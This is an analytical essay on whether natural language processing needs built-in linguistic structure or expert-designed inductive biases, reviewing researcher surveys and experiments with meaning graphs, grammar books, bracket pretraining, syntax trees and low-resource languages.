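If an inductive bias is a preference among generalisations, a tool that a trained model only consults doesn't count as one. A learner who looks up "blick" in a dictionary will still have the same preference for shape or colour when guessing what the next new word means. But the survey's wording is looser, and a respondent could reasonably have read "symbolic systems" as including a Python interpreter, which experts designed, and counted every language model that runs code as support for the item.

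Proof checking has produced some of the most impressive results of this kind. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents had written in 11 days under one researcher. The checker verified that each step followed from the rules. This makes the result trustworthy, but it doesn't show that the agents needed the checker to find a correct proof.

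It is also doubtful that formal proof is an NLP problem, because formal proofs are written in an unambiguous artificial language. Translating a theorem from English into that language is an NLP problem, but the checker can't solve it, since it would accept a valid proof of a mistranslated theorem. To count the Fermat proof as evidence for the inductive-bias item, a respondent would have to treat the checker as an inductive bias, treat mathematics as NLP, and believe that no more general system could do the job.

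Translating sentences into logic is more relevant to the survey item on linguistic structure, because the result resembles a graph of meaning. In 2023 Marcus and Doug Lenat, the founder of Cyc, asked GPT-3 to translate into Cyc's logical language a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The output looked right at first, but it made the date the agent that touched the object, an error that a correct meaning graph would have ruled out. GPT-3 dates from 2020, however, so the mistake is weak evidence about current models.

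### How researchers' opinions changed

Nobody appears to have asked NLP researchers the 2022 questions again, so there is no newer figure to compare with that year's even splits. The nearest large survey, by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), asked 475 people, about a fifth of them students, about the future of AI research in general. Slightly over 55% of them, or about 260, answered the questions about reasoning. Of these, 61.8% thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what is needed for human-level reasoning.

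This is a limited endorsement of symbolic AI. If everyone in that group answered the question, 61.8% is about 160 people, or a third of the whole sample. The group had chosen to answer questions on reasoning, and 79% of them said the topic was relevant to their own research. It is also unclear what a percentage of symbolic AI measures. If a language model passes one difficult calculation to a program, the symbolic part could be a tiny share of the computation and still be essential to the answer.

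In the same survey, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. That fits the low support for the scaling item in 2022. But general intelligence is much harder to achieve than solving problems in NLP, and AAAI published its results in March 2025, before the 2026 models existed.

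The Quanta Magazine interviews suggest why some researchers changed their minds, though not how many did. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried GPT-3 on his former students' dissertation topics and felt he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. Liam Dugan, then a doctoral student, remembered taking the 2022 survey and dismissing people who believed scaling would lead to general intelligence, "and then ChatGPT comes out". Julian Michael, who led the survey, now works on AI alignment and said NLP had to some extent become irrelevant.

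Others were impressed by the models without changing their view of language. Ray Mooney of the University of Texas at Austin still thinks the transformer is conceptually the wrong model for processing language, though he says he hadn't realised what it could do with a lot of data. Emily Bender of the University of Washington calls the shift to end-to-end chatbots "a dead end", and Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen doesn't think the field has solved language.

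Sam Bowman, a co-author of the survey, explained that the industry researchers behind much of the early work on scaling had never been closely involved with academic NLP, and that the two groups rarely talked. The survey covered only people who published at the main computational linguistics venues, so it may have missed many of the strongest believers in scale.

In a keynote at the 2026 ACL conference, Philip Resnik called the field's situation a "success catastrophe", according to Mark Liberman's summary, *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote* (2026). Resnik argued that researchers have largely stopped drawing on earlier work, treat language mainly as a way to get text in and out of AI systems, and put preparing students for industry jobs ahead of adding to knowledge. The field used to correct itself by swinging between approaches, but he thinks this no longer works because power is concentrated and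 everyone has converged on methods that need enormous resources.

If Resnik is right, the dominance of end-to-end models is poor evidence that the alternatives have failed. The success of these models does show that many tasks don't require built-in structure, but a structured system hasn't had a fair test if it never received comparable money and computing power. Liberman is less pessimistic about the field's ability to change. He notes that small research communities have often survived while their approach was out of fashion, and that the next dominant approach has always grown out of groups that seemed marginal.

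### Why NLP can rely on linguistics without building it in

In *Natural Language Processing RELIES on Linguistics*, Opitz, Wein and Schneider (2025) argue that NLP still depends on linguistics in six areas, whose initials spell RELIES: resources, evaluation, low-resource settings, interpretability, explanation and the study of language. They accept that linguistics is no longer central to how engineers build practical systems, and they found no linguistic biases in the reported training procedure of Meta's Llama 3.1.

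Some of their best examples concern evaluation. In earlier WMT research, professional translators ranked translation systems correctly, but crowd workers did not. In another study, most automatic metrics failed to properly penalise translations that reversed a negation or a sentiment. Building such a test requires knowing that a small word like "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. For resources, they cite Universal Dependencies, which provides grammatical annotations for more than 150 languages.

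None of this requires the translation system itself to contain a syntax tree. Opitz and colleagues imagine a world in which engineers had developed today's models with little understanding of how language works. They write that many of the systems "might look similar" but that the field would look very different. Someone could agree with this and still reject the structure item, which concerns what it takes to solve a problem. Opitz and colleagues also count translation and language teaching as linguistics, so a professional translator's judgment supports their argument even if it involves no formal representation.

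The two claims could still overlap. If developers could find and fix a serious error only with tests built from syntax trees, the trees would have been necessary to solve the problem even though the finished system didn't contain them. The structure item allows that reading. But language models are taking over some of the evaluation too. For the 2026 WMT test, Cohere used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge the adequacy and fluency of translations because older automatic metrics no longer agreed well with human judgments, according to *North Small Translate*. Developers still need human judgments to check such a model's judgments, but people who know the languages can provide them without drawing syntax trees.

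## What experiments show about adding linguistic structure or biases

Giving a recent language model a linguistic analysis of its input usually changes its results little, apparently because the model can already extract the same information from the text. Linguistic biases help more when a model is trained on little text. Both findings come from experiments that compare the same model with and without the added structure or bias.

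### Meaning graphs as extra input

Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) is the most popular kind of meaning graph. A program can write an AMR graph out as text, so a language model can read it alongside the original sentence. *Analyzing the Role of Semantic Representations* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-4 on five tasks, using prompts that included a graph from an automatic parser. Julian Michael, who led the survey, was a co-author.

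| Task | Score without graph | Change with graph |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising paraphrases | 78.25 | −3.04 |
| Translation | 27.52 | −0.83 |
| Recognising logical fallacies | 55.61 | −0.49 |
| Extracting events from medical papers | 39.65 | −3.87 |
| Turning questions into database queries | 43.78 | +0.61 |

The effects on individual answers were larger than these averages suggest. In the paraphrase task, adding the graph corrected 16% of GPT-4's answers and made another 20% wrong, and Jin and colleagues found it hard to predict whether it would help or hurt a given answer.

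AMR itself causes some of the errors. "Her swan song disappointed her fans" is about a final performance, but its graph contains a song and a swan, so it looks much like the graph of "Her bird song disappointed her fans". In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), graphs made GPT-4o answer too often that one sentence did not follow from another, because the graphs exaggerated small differences in wording.

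GPT-4 may also have had too little training on AMR. Jin and colleagues compare the graphs to Arabic numerals, which make arithmetic easier than number words do, but point out that a model needs training on a representation to get the most from it. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on AMR and reported large gains.

Nguyen, Staiano and Sullivan (2026), in *On the (In)effectiveness of AMR Augmentation for Large Language Models*, could not reproduce those gains. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on nine tasks, with and without graphs. They also first trained some models to turn graphs back into sentences, in case the models were ignoring the graphs. Only two of 36 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, one in favour of graphs and one against, which is about as many as chance alone would produce.

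The earlier gains probably came from a weak baseline. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Zhang and colleagues' Llama scored 35.5 with plain text and 54.9 with added meaning representations. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, the same model scored 90.9 with plain text. They could not reproduce Zhang and colleagues' set-up exactly because the code was not public. Several of the tasks were too easy to leave much room for improvement, but meaning representations didn't help on harder tasks with longer texts either.

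The main exception is a dialogue summarisation test in *Can LLMs Interpret and Leverage Structured Linguistic Representations?* (Raut, Zhu and Pacheco, 2025). When the prompt contained no examples, adding graphs raised the similarity between Llama 3.1 8B's summaries and human ones from 66% to 76%. But after some training on dialogue summaries, Llama reached 75% without graphs and 76% with them, so most of the benefit was available without any linguistic analysis. Phi-3 and Mistral 7B did not show similar gains.

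### Learning a language from a grammar book

Meaning graphs may be redundant in English because models have read so much of it. Kalamang, a recently documented language with almost no text online, is a better test of what explicit grammar can add. Tanzer and colleagues created Machine Translation from One Book, a task in which a model translates between Kalamang and English using a 500-page grammar book. They concluded that models could learn to do this from the book, which seemed to be a rare case of linguistics directly helping a language model.

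But grammar books also contain example sentences with translations. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024), Aycock, Stap and colleagues separated the examples from the explanations, which make up about four fifths of the text, and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. The scores below measure, from 0 to 100, how closely the output matches the characters and words of a reference translation.

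| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Cleaned-up sentence pairs | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| The same pairs with glosses | 33.7 | 32.8 |

Adding the explanations to the examples made no real difference when translating into English. It raised the score for translating into Kalamang by 3.6 points, but Aycock and colleagues attribute the gain to vocabulary. Across all the prompts they tried, scores rose with the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt, and the whole book did no better than expected from its vocabulary. They also found no benefit from the explanations in Nepali or Guarani.

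The last two rows of the table are more favourable to linguistics. A gloss is a linguist's piece-by-piece analysis of a sentence. For example, it divides the Kalamang word "sorat" into "sor" (fish) and "at", which marks the fish as the object of the verb. Adding glosses improved translation into Kalamang by 7.1 points, so discrete linguistic analysis was useful here, although part of the benefit may have come from the word meanings they supply. Glosses were not necessary for reaching the score achieved with them, however, since a much smaller translation model, NLLB, reached 34.2 after training on the same sentence pairs without glosses.

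Grammar helped slightly with tasks closer to a linguist's work. Aycock and colleagues gave Gemini a list of Kalamang's general features, such as word order, together with the book's examples. Gemini then labelled 46.1% of word parts correctly, compared with 45.4% with the examples alone and 40.1% with the whole book.

None of the systems translated Kalamang well, and the test had only 100 sentences. Gemini 1.5 Flash dates from 2024, and a stronger model might apply written rules that it could not. The result is therefore better evidence about the models of that time than about the value of grammar.

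### Training on brackets before English

Researchers can also change what a model tends to learn, instead of giving it an analysis of each sentence. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, did this by training models on strings of brackets before English. In "The dogs that chased the cat are tired", "are" has to agree with "dogs", much as a closing bracket has to match an earlier opening one. Their method works as follows:

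1. A program generates strings by opening or closing brackets at random. There are 64 types of bracket, and every opening bracket must have a matching closing one. Pairs can cross, as in "([{])}".
2. A new model learns to predict the next bracket, using about 30 million tokens of these strings.
3. The model keeps the weights it has learned and begins ordinary training on English web pages.
4. The researchers compare it with an identical model that started directly with English.

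With 1 billion parameters, the model trained first on brackets needed 33% fewer tokens than the other model to predict English equally well (1.10 billion, including the brackets, versus 1.63 billion). It also did better on tests of grammar.

The control experiments suggest that the rules behind the brackets matter. In tests on a model with 160 million parameters, training on random strings made the model worse at predicting English, and strings that imitated only the short-range statistics of the brackets helped less than real bracket strings. A short warm-up on brackets worked best, and too much bracket training was harmful.

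It isn't clear whether the benefit shrinks with scale, because Hu and colleagues tested nothing large enough to tell. Bracket training helped at both 160 million and 1 billion parameters, but 1.63 billion tokens is only about 1/20,000 of the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. For a model of that kind, a saving of half a billion tokens would be negligible, while a saving of 33% would be about 11 trillion tokens.

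Bracket training is an expert-designed bias, but it may not be specifically linguistic. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training on abstract data first has similar benefits for computer code and informal mathematics. A respondent could count bracket training towards the survey's item on inductive biases, though it is doubtful that the bias is "strong", since later training can override what the model learned from the brackets.

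### Training models to follow syntax trees

Other methods teach a model the syntax of actual sentences. In *Transformer Grammars* (2022), models that learned to build syntax trees did better than ordinary transformers on grammar tests after training on about 40 million words. But these models are slow to use because they generate a tree along with every sentence. Yoshida, Someya and Oseki (2024), in *Tree-Planted Transformers*, avoided this by using trees only during training. Their method trains the attention mechanism to focus more on words that are close together in the tree, such as "dogs" and "are" in the earlier example, even when they are far apart in the sentence. These models also beat ordinary transformers on a grammar test.

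The benefit depends on having correct trees. In *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (2025), models did much worse on grammar with meaningless trees that always branched in the same direction than with real ones. In *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024), models that had a tree-shaped design but had to infer their own trees improved only slightly.

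Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, compared three biases in the same small transformer, trained on 10 million words. One version started with brackets, another used Yoshida and colleagues' trees, and a third attended more to recent words early in training, to imitate a young child's limited memory. The trees gave the best results on three broad grammar tests, followed by the preference for recent words.

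The biases made much less difference on constructions that linguists have used to argue for inborn grammar. Trees helped with the English questions from the debate over move-first and move-main, and with reflexives, where a learner has to know which noun "herself" can refer to. They didn't help with "islands", the parts of a sentence that a question word cannot come from, as in the ungrammatical "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" No bias improved results on all the constructions.

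The comparison also favoured the model with trees. An existing parser produced the trees, and such parsers typically learn from sentences that people have already analysed, so the model benefited from human knowledge beyond what its 10 million words contained.

Much more text can make up for the missing biases. The table shows how often models without these additions preferred the grammatical sentence in a pair, where guessing would give 50%.

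| Training text | Questions | Islands | Reflexives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | 55.0% | 67.9% | 53.4% |
| 100 million words | 51.9% | 81.5% | 73.1% |
| 40 gigabytes (GPT-2) | 78.7% | 95.1% | 77.5% |

GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on every type of sentence in the test. Its training data may have included linguists' discussions of these constructions, but the test used newly generated sentences, so memorised examples alone are unlikely to explain the result. For these parts of English, syntactic supervision seems to reduce the amount of training data a model needs, but it does not seem to be necessary.

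More text does not always help if it is the wrong kind. English speakers can say "When do you wanna laugh?" but can't shorten "Who do you want to laugh?" to "Who do you wanna laugh?" GPT-2 preferred the correct sentence only 43.6% of the time, probably because "wanna" is rare in writing. A model trained on only 100 million words, many of them from speech, did so 92.1% of the time.

### Learning from as much text as a child hears

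Children learn from far less language than leading models do. In the BabyLM challenge, researchers train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder category. The 2025 edition, which received 32 models, also limited how many times a model could be trained on the same text.

The best entries in the third BabyLM Challenge didn't rely on linguistic theory. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that changes to the architecture or the training task worked best. In the 10-million-word category, the highest-scoring entry on language tasks was trained to fill in hidden words, with a focus on those it had most trouble predicting. In the 100-million-word category, no new entry beat GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, which is trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. These methods are expert-designed biases in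 a loose sense, but they contain no grammar. The challenge is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison because entries differ in many ways and few tried linguistic biases.

GPT-BERT chose the grammatical sentence in 81% of pairs on a broad test after training on 10 million words, and in 86% after 100 million. People score about 90%. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) note in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* that children reach adult-like syntax by about age five, after hearing roughly 50 million words, while BabyLM models do much worse on the rarer constructions. They conclude that the models' results neither disprove the argument for inborn grammar nor show that inborn grammar is necessary.

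This gap matters less for the survey than for theories of how children learn language. An NLP system for English isn't limited to 50 million words, so even if children need an inborn grammar, engineers may not need to build one. That reasoning doesn't apply to a language with only 50 million words of text in total. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that the 2026 edition of BabyLM added Dutch and Chinese, but both languages have plenty of text outside the competition.

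### Hand-written tools for languages with little text

Languages with little digital text offer the best remaining support for the structure item. Aycock and colleagues note that more than half of the world's languages have both a dictionary and a grammar, though most lack enough text to train a language model.

Researchers at UiT The Arctic University of Norway have turned linguists' descriptions of North Sámi, a language spoken in northern Norway, Sweden and Finland, into spelling checkers. North Sámi words change in the middle as well as at the end. For example, "guolli" means "fish", and "guoli" can mean "of the fish". The researchers wrote rules for these changes by hand. With these rules, the software can recognise "guoli" as a form of "guolli", label its grammatical case, and produce correct forms that appear in no existing text.

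That is an advantage over learning only from text, which may not contain most forms of a rare word. The labels are also discrete and come from linguistic theory, as the structure item requires. With the text available today, hand-written rules may be the only practical way to cover the whole vocabulary reliably.

But this doesn't make them necessary in the stronger sense. Speakers could write more text, or a model could learn some of the patterns from a related language such as Finnish. The Kalamang experiments suggest that extra examples can be very effective. When Aycock and colleagues gave NLLB another 400 sentence pairs, its score rose from 34.2 to 38.7 into Kalamang and from 28.6 to 36.9 into English. A fair comparison would give linguists and speakers the same number of working hours, then test whether the linguists' rules or the speakers' new sentences produced the better tool. If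 the rules did, writing them would be the more efficient use of time, but they would be necessary only if no realistic amount of new text could replace them.

Rules can also produce training data for a neural network. As with tests built from syntax trees, linguistic structure could then be needed to build a spelling checker without being part of the finished program.

### Syntax learned from text alone

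Models may do without supplied syntax because they learn something similar themselves. To test this, Yang and colleagues removed from the training text every sentence they identified as direct evidence for the correct rule. After training on 10 million words, their transformers still did better than chance on all the main constructions, and putting the sentences back made no consistent difference. The models must have drawn on indirect evidence from other sentences. But they chose the correct question only 55.7% of the time, so they had learned only a slight preference for it.

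Nguyen and colleagues found a similar explanation for the failure of meaning graphs. They used the probabilities models assign to text to test whether the graphs gave the models new information about who did what to whom. The graphs added nothing the models could not already extract from the sentence.

These tests measure what a model can do but give little evidence of how it does it. Hu and colleagues looked for the mechanism in the model that had trained on brackets. They identified the half of its attention heads, the units that draw information from earlier tokens, that mattered most for predicting brackets. After the model had learned English, they disabled the other half. The model did much better on English grammar than it did with a random half disabled, though worse than with all its heads intact.

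This is stronger evidence than finding a syntax tree in a model's internal vectors, because it shows that the model uses these heads. But training on brackets had shaped the heads before the model was trained on any English. The experiment therefore shows that a transformer can reuse heads shaped by nested patterns when it learns a language, but not that it would have developed the same heads from text alone.

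Syntax that a model learns from text counts against the inductive-bias item, because no expert designed it. It would support the structure item only if researchers found that models develop something equivalent to discrete trees or meaning graphs and cannot solve an important problem without it.
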